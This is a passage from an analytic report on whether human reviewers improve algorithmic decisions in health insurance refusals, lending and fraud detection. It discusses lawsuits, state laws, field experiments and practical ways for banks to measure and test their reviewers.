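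The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the tool or naviHealth's staff and policies were responsible, because they all arrived together. In September 2026 the court moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert witnesses to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). UnitedHealth noted in its September reply that the court had not approved the case as a class action.

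### Overturned appeals are not an error rate

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew nH Predict was inaccurate because patients won over 90% of their appeals. Social media posts called this a "90% error rate", but the figure covers only refusals that patients challenged. Even if appeals overturned every wrongful refusal they reviewed and no others, the figure would not show how many unchallenged refusals were wrong.

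| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 60 | 600 |
| Appeals | 60 | 60 |
| Appeals overturned | 55 | 55 |
| Share of appeals overturned | 92% | 92% |
| Share of all refusals that were wrong | 6% | 60% |

Nearly all patients wrongly refused by insurer A appealed, compared with fewer than one in ten of those wrongly refused by insurer B. Someone who saw only the appeals could not tell the insurers apart.

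The real figures leave the share of wrong refusals almost as uncertain. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least about 10% of all refusals were wrong. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, the share was about 98%. Appeals can be much rarer. According to PBS News Hour, federal data for 2021 showed that health insurers issued more than 49 million refusals and customers appealed about 0.2% of them.

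A successful appeal does not always mean that the original decision was careless, because the patient's doctor may have sent new evidence. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the late stages of appeal to keep them out of court. If so, some reversals reflect legal tactics rather than errors. But very ill people may be too weak to appeal even when they have a strong case.

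According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals of skilled nursing care ended in approval, compared with 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. Both rates are high, but the gap between them is too small to show that nH Predict was worse than other insurers' methods.

As with blocked payments, a better method is to have independent experts, in this case clinicians, check a random sample of refusals. The US health department's inspector general did this for refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Its 2022 report found that 13% of refused requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules, a share far below the success rate of appeals.

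### State laws on who may refuse

Several US states have passed laws to keep software from refusing medical care on its own. California's SB 1120, signed in 2024, also requires the software to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data. Other states passed their laws in 2025, and some of these took effect in 2026.

| State law | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
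| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a doctor or another competent, licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make a decision to refuse, even in part |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not refuse, delay or change care, and insurers must report whether they used it in refusals |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal on medical grounds |
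| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each medical refusal and use independent judgement |

Arizona's rule best addresses the complaint about PxDx. Rucker and colleagues reported that many states already required a company doctor to review medical refusals in 2023, and Cigna's doctors signed the company's refusals. Requiring a doctor's decision therefore adds little if the doctor can make it without opening the file. Nebraska's rule seems the easiest to satisfy formally, because an insurer can add a hurried reviewer and say that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

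Many patients also fall outside these laws. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most US workers who get insurance through their jobs. The ruling in the UnitedHealth case shows that states can do little to regulate Medicare Advantage beyond licensing insurers and checking their finances. Medicare's own rules already require a doctor or another suitable health professional to review refusals on medical grounds, and UnitedHealth says this happens.

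There appears to be no published evidence that the state laws have reduced refusals or made them more accurate. Fewer refusals would not be enough to show that a law had improved decisions, since an insurer might approve more useless treatment or take longer to decide. A state could compare an insurer's refusals before and after the law with the same insurer's refusals in a state without one, and have independent clinicians check a random sample from each group. Maryland's reports may show how often insurers use software in refusals, but they depend on what insurers count as software, and Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

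## What experiments show about reviewers correcting a machine's errors

To test whether reviewers correct a machine's mistakes, an experiment can compare people deciding alone, the machine deciding alone, and people deciding with the machine's advice. Few experiments in finance include all three, and leaving one out can change the conclusion.

### Better than people, or better than the machine?

To decide whether human review reduces errors, a lender that already has a model needs to compare reviewed decisions with the model's own. Suppose unaided underwriters make the right decision on 80% of applications, the model on 90%, and underwriters who see the model's advice on 86%. A researcher could correctly report that AI cut the underwriters' errors by 30%, even though their review added four errors per hundred applications compared with using the model alone.

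A stricter test compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone. In this example the model does better, so the result is the same as when the combination is compared with the model. The results can differ when people do better than the model. If the underwriters alone get 90% of decisions right, the model alone 80%, and the two together 86%, review improves on the model, but the lender would do better to use the underwriters alone.

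A reviewer who corrects most of a machine's mistakes can still increase the total number of errors if the machine is already accurate. Suppose she corrects 60% of the machine's wrong decisions and wrongly reverses 5% of its right ones. If the machine makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases, she corrects 120 and adds 40, which reduces the total to 120. If it makes only 40 mistakes, she corrects 24 and adds 48, which raises the total to 64.

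In general, if the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *a* of its wrong decisions and reverses a share *b* of its right ones, review reduces the number of errors only if

*e* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

In the example, the limit is about 7.7%. This assumes that all errors are equally costly, which is seldom true, but it shows why the relative skill of the reviewer and the machine matters so much. As machines improve, reviewers have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn.

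It also supports sending only the doubtful cases to people. A model that is wrong on 4% of all payments might be wrong on 30% of those in the review band, where the same reviewer would be well worth having. However, she may judge these cases less accurately than ordinary ones, because what makes a case hard for the model can also make it hard for her.

### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it divided each difference in performance by how much performance varied between participants. On this scale, researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

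People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% range 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually helped people, but on average, leaving the task to the stronger of the two would have produced better results.

The average combines two kinds of experiment with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71).

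One team's experiments illustrate this well because each task used the same screen design, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people using the AI made four more errors per hundred than the AI alone, but on the bird task they made 17 fewer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since participants who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for overruling the AI.

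In more than 95% of the systems, as in ordinary review, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On tasks that required a choice from fixed options, as loan approval does, the person and the AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44). On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or an image, they performed better by 0.19, but the range ran from a small loss to a medium gain.

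These averages are not a reliable forecast for a bank. The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The participants included doctors, students and people doing small paid tasks online, and many presumably had less training and less at stake than a fraud analyst. A standardised difference in performance also does not measure how serious the remaining errors were.

The AI in those experiments is also old. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

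Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so over nine-tenths of the results cannot show whether the human reviewer was worth keeping. The larger loss in 2026 does not establish that reviewers are getting worse compared with machines, because the ranges overlap and the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments.

The agents may have missed papers or misread results. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, and otherwise relied on a second AI agent from a different family of models. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models studied are probably older than those banks now buy. Still, with newer AI and different studies, the analysis reached much the same conclusion as the earlier one, which makes the conclusion more credible.

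### Lenders who could adjust a credit model

The most encouraging field experiment in finance concerns trade credit, where a supplier lets customers pay after delivery. The US company Credit2B used a neural network trained on millions of past transactions to give suppliers a credit score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that used this service and lent to almost 500,000 customers.

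In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half of these lenders a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down. These lenders were encouraged by email and in a webinar to use it when they had information the model lacked. The rest continued to see a fixed recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

With the slider, the gap between the credit lenders gave and the credit the model recommended grew by about 18 percentage points more than in the control group. Lenders moved credit between customers without lending more in total, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases.

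Costello and colleagues report that late payment then fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider (95% range roughly 5% to 21%). A payment counted as late if it slipped from current to as much as 30 days overdue, which is much milder than what most people would call default. The average credit score of the slider group's customers, measured by a separate credit bureau, also rose by 2.8 points more on a 100-point scale (about 0.9 to 4.6).

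Nearly all the improvement came from private companies without social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private companies with such accounts, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. This pattern is consistent with lenders helping mainly by supplying facts the model lacked. Their files contained comments such as "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer", which a supplier may learn months before it appears in any database. Lenders had recorded a comment about 18% of the customers whose credit departed most from the model's recommendation, compared with 6% of the others.

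However, the slider only gave one group more discretion than the other, so the experiment did not compare people with a machine acting alone. Before the experiment began, credit in both groups differed from the model's recommendation by about 51% on average, because many lenders could depart from it by other means. A supplier therefore cannot learn from this study what would happen if it let the model set every limit.

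The results also cover only the two months after lenders first used the slider. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, which makes chance findings in the subgroups more likely. However, a separate statistical method identified similar groups of customers as those whose credit lenders adjusted most. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The borrowers were businesses, so the study provides little evidence about people applying for credit cards.

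Lenders used their freedom for more than judging risk. In the 2019 paper, lenders with the slider had worse late-payment results among customers with many other suppliers, though this estimate is imprecise. Their total orders grew much faster than the control group's, so some may have accepted slower payment in return for more sales, but the true effect on orders could have been close to zero. The abstract of the published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), instead describes the benefits as stronger in competitive markets. The results for that subgroup probably deserve little weight.

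### A machine against underwriters in car lending

In another large experiment, the machine did better than people. One of the ten largest US car lenders introduced automated underwriting in 2013. Software randomly sent about half of the applications to the machine and the rest to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, analysed about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to about 140,000 loans.

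| Outcome | Machine compared with people | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability, against 26.4% for people | 2.7 points higher | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Share of loans that defaulted | 1.6 points lower | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Annual interest rate | 0.44 points higher | 0.37 to 0.51 |

In relative terms, the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable and 6.8% less likely to default. The profit figures for many loans are partly estimates because the researchers could not follow them to the end. Among the roughly 19,000 loans they could follow fully, the gain was similar, at 2.5 points.

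One reason seems to be that the underwriters wanted to win business. Lenders bid against one another for each loan, and this lender put extra restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loan was more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a cluster of loans just below that limit, where they could still offer risky borrowers an attractive rate. These loans went to people with lower credit scores and more debt. After three years, the default rate in this narrow range was eight percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the human underwriters' loans.

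The machine's advantage was also larger for complex loans, which the researchers defined as those whose outcomes were hardest to predict. In the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report that the underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's performance stayed fairly steady.

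This casts doubt on the common advice to give people the hard cases. The advice may still be right when a person can get more information, for example by phoning an employer about an irregular income. But an underwriter with the same file as the machine may also find those applications harder to judge.

Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, asked whether the machine outperformed underwriters because their incentives were worse or because it processed information better. The answer matters to a lender choosing a remedy, because changing a bonus scheme that rewards winning loans can improve incentives but won't help an underwriter combine thirty variables in her head. Both probably played a part, since the cluster at 125% points to incentives and the results on complex loans point to information processing.

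Nobody in this experiment reviewed the machine's decisions, so its results support replacing the underwriters with this machine, at least if profit is the aim, but cannot show whether having a person check some of the decisions would have improved them. Lenders also seem less convinced than the results might suggest. Khoei finds in *When Models Fail* that the use of automated underwriting varies considerably between and within car lenders, and examines whether such systems cope when a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic makes their data less reliable.

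### Why judgement helped suppliers more than underwriters

The two lending experiments tested different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. The suppliers started from the model's recommendation and could change it where they saw a reason to, while the underwriters had to judge every application sent to them. A supplier who is a poor judge of credit in general may still know something important about three customers in a hundred, and the slider let her use that knowledge while keeping the model's recommendation for the other 97.

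The suppliers also knew more about their customers. A firm that delivers flour to a bakery every week can tell whether the bakery is busy and whether its owner has stopped returning calls. A car lender's underwriter typically sees an application from someone she has never met, sent by a dealer who wants the sale to go ahead. Where the suppliers had little information that the model lacked, as with listed companies, their judgement added nothing measurable either.

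The rewards for lending may also have differed. A supplier loses its own goods if the customer fails to pay, but it earns a margin on the sale, so it may sensibly accept some risk. An underwriter who lowers the interest rate to win a bad loan leaves her employer with the loss, so her departure from a standard price is a poor sign that she has noticed something.

A bank that wants the suppliers' result should therefore ask what its reviewers can find out that the model cannot. The analyst who rang the customer about her £1,800 payment could learn things the model couldn't, but an analyst who looks at the same data as the model and has a target of fifteen alerts an hour probably can't.

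### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

A reviewer who does little to improve a model's accuracy might still be useful if she notices when it treats some people unfairly. The EU's AI Act relies partly on human oversight to prevent such unfairness. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this safeguard in 2023 with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

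In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes to simulate work. They also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return, which simulated repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict how well each person had done. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out the last two.

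Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to decide without AI, 474 to see advice from the fair AI and 477 to see advice from the generic one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. They warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

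| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Nationality bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The reviewers did not correct the generic AI's bias against women, although they had tended to favor women when they had no advice. The fair AI removed the gender gap but left the nationality gap. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as strongly with AI as without it.

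These reviewers often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreements did not cancel out its bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so automation bias does not readily explain the result. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. A manager who saw such a high override rate might easily have concluded that oversight was working.

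Most participants would also have earned more by following either AI every time. Because they followed it so loosely, those with AI earned no more than those without. But letting the generic AI decide everything would have applied its preference for men in full, a worse outcome for women.

These results may not apply directly to a loan department, because the professionals knew nothing about an applicant that the AI didn't know, could not ask questions, and had to choose one person from each pair rather than approve or refuse each application. The task of adding up numbers is also a poor substitute for a real job. The main results also combine banking and hiring. The generic models looked more accurate than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%), but the researchers did not set aside separate data for a final test, so both figures may be too high.

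The researchers then interviewed 13 participants and ran workshops with them. Participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A bank could address these problems more easily than change its reviewers' prejudices. The Joint Research Centre concludes in its own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

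### Fraud analysts, scores and explanations

Research with working fraud analysts is much rarer than research with students, and the samples are tiny. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues at Feedzai tested what analysts should see on their screens. They used a real system that protected an online retailer and had analysts accept or decline payments whose scores fell in the review band.

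The analysts worked with the payment data alone, then with the data and the model's score, and then with an explanation of the score as well. The explanation listed the details that had raised or lowered the score, such as a mismatch between the delivery address and the billing email. The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw only the data. Their accuracy fell when the score was added, and the explanations restored only part of it.

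One possible reason that seeing the score led to worse decisions is that every payment in the review band has a middling score, so it does little to separate fraud from honest payments. An analyst who gives the score much weight may look less carefully at the address or purchase history, which could be more useful. Her faster work could still be worthwhile if it lets her review alerts that would otherwise expire.

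A follow-up study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), reached a different conclusion, finding no evidence that explanations improved analysts' decisions. The researchers changed the experiment to more closely resemble the analysts' ordinary work. Three professional fraud analysts saw the data alone, the data with a score, or the data and score with an explanation from one of three widely used methods. The researchers also planned a comparison with explanations from an ad hoc method, as a rough placebo.

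With only three analysts, either result could reflect who happened to take part. If explanations helped half of all analysts and hindered the other half, there would still be a one-in-four chance that three analysts chosen at random would all be helped or all be hindered. Having each of them review hundreds more payments would measure those three people more precisely, but would not make them more typical. Simulated analysts, like those in the FiFAR dataset, can't substitute for more real ones.

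The pooled studies do not settle whether explanations help reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. Their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but this was an exploratory comparison between different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. People who do better with explanations than they would alone might also still do worse than the machine.

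### Newer studies with finance staff

There appears to be no published randomised study in which finance staff reviewed a language model's decisions about real customers. Recent work is mostly about other kinds of model, or about advice rather than decisions.

A field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, comes closest to testing human review directly. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In some cases, disagreeing with the AI led to better outcomes for both lender and borrower. Lu's paper, *The Power of Disagreement*, appears in the same journal as the car-loan experiment.

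This result fits the suppliers' experience better than that of the professionals in Italy and Germany, who disagreed often and gained nothing. Encouraging disagreement presumably helps only when people have a way to tell which recommendations are wrong. Comparing critical and uncritical officers is also not enough to show whether either group did better than the AI would have alone.

*The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a lender in China's Zhejiang province that had people make its small-business loan decisions from 2016 to 2020. The lender then let AI decide alone until mid-2023, when it brought loan officers back to work with the AI, evidently because it thought people added something. This was not an experiment, and the pandemic, the economy and the mix of borrowers all changed over those years, so a fall in defaults from one period to the next could have had many causes. Randomly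 assigning applications among the three arrangements for a few months would have provided much better evidence.

A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans before running an experiment, aims to recruit 200 to 300 loan officers, loan processors and underwriters, a much larger sample than three fraud analysts. The organisers plan to exclude participants who fail checks on attention and time. This makes sense in a study, but it may remove the hurried reviewers a bank should worry about.

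### When review helped

No field experiment in lending or fraud described here compared all three arrangements directly.

| Study | People alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | No | No | Yes, with more or less freedom to adjust |
| Jansen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Yes | Estimated, with no separate group | Yes |
| Fraud analysts | Yes | No separate group | Yes |

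Even so, the results suggest that review is most likely to work when reviewers are already good at the task without the machine, or have information that it lacks. The power to override is not enough, since the professionals in the discrimination experiment overrode the machine freely but to little effect. The car-loan results suggest that reviewers also need a reason to care about the right outcome, because people who gain from approving loans tend to find grounds for approving them.

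Dividing the work between a person and a machine may be better than having the person repeat what the machine did. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains when people and AI handled different parts of a task, including when compared with the better of the two working alone. In a fraud team, the model might rank the payments while the analyst finds out whether the customer has been talking to a stranger on the phone. The finding comes from comparing different experiments, so it doesn't show that dividing the work caused the larger gains, but it fits the suppliers' results.

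These conditions partly answer Green's objection that people cannot do what oversight policies require, since some people can do it in some cases when they have the right information. But a bank cannot assume that its own reviewers are among them, and its reviewers become more likely to do harm as its model improves.

None of the randomised studies whose results are reported here measured the harm that wrong decisions caused customers, such as a missed rent payment after a blocked transfer or an illness that worsened after an insurer refused treatment. Most measured accuracy, late payment, profit or which applicant a participant chose. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) set out to learn whether customers benefit from human involvement. They worked with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice from AI alone and from AI with a human adviser.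 However, customers can ignore bad investment advice, unlike a freeze on their account.

The car-loan experiment shows how much a measure like profit can leave out. The machine's borrowers defaulted less often, which was probably good for them, but they also paid about $44 more in interest each year for every $10,000 they owed. Only about 7% of applications became loans, and the study did not follow the other applicants, so it could not show how many of them the machine or the underwriters had wrongly turned away.

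## Checking that reviewers add something, and deciding when to relax review

Reviewers who catch errors during a pilot may catch far fewer a year later. A bank therefore has to keep measuring what its reviewers add, and it can use the same measurements to decide when they can safely check fewer cases.

### Why review gets worse

Automation bias often develops through experience. An analyst who has found the machine right on 200 alerts in a row has some reason to trust it, so she checks the next one less carefully. She may follow a wrong recommendation that the file contradicts, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. She also has fewer chances to learn that the machine can be wrong when it is more accurate.

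Time targets make this worse because agreeing is usually quicker than disagreeing. If she must close twelve alerts an hour and an override takes fifteen minutes of phone calls and written reasons, each override puts her two alerts behind.

Blame can have a similar effect. If she wrongly agrees with the machine, her manager will probably blame the machine too, but if she wrongly overrides it, the mistake is hers alone. Suppose a wrong override brings her three times as much blame as a wrong agreement. To minimize blame, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure that the machine is wrong, even if the bank would want her to override at 50%.

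### How often people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer with plenty of time and no fear of blame may miss errors because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task that imitated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that the share of tools they missed was about four times as high when 1% of the pictures contained a tool as when 50% did.

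The effect also seems to occur in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, they missed 12%. The radiologists knew the second reading was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

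*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals showed much the same shift as novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average shift may be too high.

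An alert queue resembles these experiments in some ways. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of cases, and a machine might well be wrong that often. The task closest to bank work is probably the one in Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), *When experience does not promote expertise*, where people compared a face with the photograph on an identity card. Security professionals, like other people, accepted more fake cards when fakes were rare, although the first experiment had only 24 professionals.

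But a fraud analyst's work differs from searching a picture for a shape. She can phone the customer, and she gets less feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every case whether they were right, presumably because it kept reminding them that targets were rare. In some sorting tasks without feedback, other researchers found the opposite, with people counting more and more things as targets. An anti-money-laundering analyst, who almost never learns the truth, could therefore drift towards reporting too many customers. The experiments give a bank good reason to measure its own reviewers, but not to assume they miss 30% of errors.

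The overall detection rate may also hide blind spots. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A fraud team might similarly be good at spotting stolen cards but bad at catching a kind of fraud it sees twice a year.

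Slowing people down doesn't seem to help much. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list a forced delay before answering among several remedies that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. This would make sense if Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, are right about the cause, because people's minds can keep wandering during a delay. Incentives look a little more promising. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, though rarity still had the stronger effect.

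### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. Reviewers correct 120 of these errors (40%) but overturn 1% of the 9,700 correct decisions, which adds 97 errors. The total falls only from 300 to 277.

These reviewers made 217 overrides, a rate of 2.2%. Other teams could have the same rate and very different results.

| | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
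|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 200 | 17 | 117 |
| Team B (the example) | 120 | 97 | 277 |
| Team C | 20 | 197 | 477 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell which team was halving the errors and which was increasing them by more than half.

The bank also has to know which kinds of error the reviewers corrected. The earlier costs were £500 for a missed fraud, £40 for a wrongful block and £4 for a review. At those costs, if team B's corrections all stopped frauds and its mistakes all blocked honest customers, it saved the bank £60,000, caused £3,880 of harm and cost £40,000 in reviews, a net gain of about £16,000. If its corrections all released honest payments and its mistakes all let frauds through, it saved £4,800 and caused £48,500 of harm, before the cost of the reviews.

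Changes in the override rate are still worth investigating. The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggested also investigating overrides that point to a widespread mismatch between what an agent does and what its overseers want.

### Ways to check the reviewers

The costs below assume five minutes for each review.

| Check | What the bank learns | Rough monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test cases | What share of known errors reviewers catch | 17 hours for 200 cases, plus preparation |
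| Blind second review | Whether another person reaches the same decision | 33 hours for 400 cases |
| Judgement before advice | Whether the advice improves decisions | 7 hours, at an extra minute for 400 cases |
| Time per case | Whether a real review was possible | Almost nothing |
| Comparing reviewers | Whether the result depends on who reviews | Almost nothing if software assigns cases at random |

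Seeded test cases, which have known right answers, are the most direct check on whether reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, their true detection rate is probably between 31% and 50%. That is precise enough to show that a team misses at least half of such errors, but not to judge individuals. If ten reviewers see ten seeded errors each, one who catches four could have a true rate from about 17% to 69%. The bank should also seed cases that the machine got right, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

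The mammogram study shows that seeding can work without disrupting the job. Evans and colleagues gave the test cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records, and no radiologist reported recognising one. Seeding is harder in a bank, because an analyst may phone the customer and an invented customer can't answer. The bank can use seeded cases where staff work only from the file, or have a colleague play the customer. It must also make sure that a test case never freezes a real account or leads to a suspicious activity report.

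The known frauds that a bank can use as test cases may be easier to spot than the rest, because somebody discovered them. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this problem by including mammograms that doctors had read as normal even though the cancer was visible in hindsight. A bank could similarly use frauds that its analysts released and customers later reported.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 extra displays that contained the letter, with feedback, made the students better at finding it in the ordinary displays, with no clear rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays contained it. A bank that seeds only stolen-card cases may therefore make its analysts better at spotting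 stolen cards but not other fraud. Airports in many countries similarly project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags, and screeners who do badly may have to retrain.

Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared two people reading each image with one person reading it among many seeded images, for the same total work. Seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and they did not convincingly improve at telling images with targets from those without. The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each, but they suggest that a bank should use seeding mainly to measure its reviewers.

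In blind second review, another analyst judges a sample of cases without seeing the first analyst's decision or the machine's. This works on real cases and can catch kinds of error nobody thought to seed. Its main weakness is that both analysts may make the same mistake. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* distinguishes misses due to chance from those caused by something about the case itself. If each analyst misses 30% of errors by chance, both miss only 9%, but if everyone misses the same 30%, the second analyst catches none of the errors the first one missed.

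This also affects estimates of how many errors both analysts missed. Suppose each finds 60 errors, 40 of them the same, so together they find 80. If their misses are unrelated, the total is about 60 × 60 / 40 = 90, which leaves about 10 that neither found. If some errors are hard for everyone to find, the true total is higher.

The bank may do better by moving the second review out of the ordinary queue. Radiologists missed 15 cancers in daily work, but all six readers found seven of them in the later session, so those seven were not especially hard to see. A second analyst with a small batch and plenty of time might likewise catch what a colleague working in the ordinary queue would miss. Someone still has to settle disagreements, preferably with new evidence such as a call to the customer.

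Having analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice helps to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. Suppose the machine is wrong in 30 cases. An analyst gives the same wrong answer before seeing the advice in 12, switches to the machine's answer in 10 and keeps her own correct answer in 8. Hiding the advice might help with the 10, but she needs better information or training for the 12. However, she may not try very hard on her first answer if she knows she will see the machine's afterwards.

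Time records are good for identifying reviews too short to be real, such as Cigna's 1.2-second refusals, but a long review may just mean that the analyst was away from the case. Analysts can also meet a minimum time per case by waiting. It is more useful to record whether they opened the documents that would have revealed an error.

Comparing reviewers takes little effort, but a bank can easily mistake luck for skill. If every reviewer has a true override rate of 2% and reviews 500 cases, most will override between 4 and 17. A reviewer with 40 overrides is clearly doing something different, but she may be the only one reviewing carefully, so the bank has to check a sample of her overrides before it retrains her.

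### Testing the checkpoint itself

All these checks measure reviewers, but a bank wants to know what would happen without them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (*Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026) define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The most direct way to test this is to choose a group of low-risk cases that people now review, let a random half skip review, and compare the outcomes of the two halves.

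For example, a bank might run a trial on payments under £200 in the lower part of the review band. Software assigns each payment to one of two halves before anyone looks at it. An analyst decides as usual in one half, while the machine's provisional decision takes effect in the other. The bank then compares errors, money lost, customers' waiting times and complaints. It should count each payment in the half to which the software assigned it, even if an analyst stepped in, and look for errors equally hard in both halves.

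If 10,000 reviewed payments contain 277 errors and 10,000 unreviewed ones contain 300, the 95% range for the effect of review runs from 69 fewer errors to 23 more. Reliably detecting a real difference of this size would take about 83,000 payments in each group.

But the bank may only need to know whether review prevents enough errors to cover its cost. Reviewing 10,000 payments at £4 each costs £40,000. If an error costs £500 on average, review has to prevent 80 errors to break even. The highest estimate in the range is 69, so this test would already be a fairly strong reason to stop reviewing every such payment.

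The bank can measure the effect on errors with less work by investigating the overrides, because review changes the decision only in those cases. In the example, 120 overrides were right and 97 were wrong, so the 95% range for the net effect is from 52 fewer errors to 6 more. This range is much narrower and requires only 217 investigations. However, this method can't be used to measure how review affects waiting times and complaints, and the bank may never learn whether some blocked payments were fraudulent.

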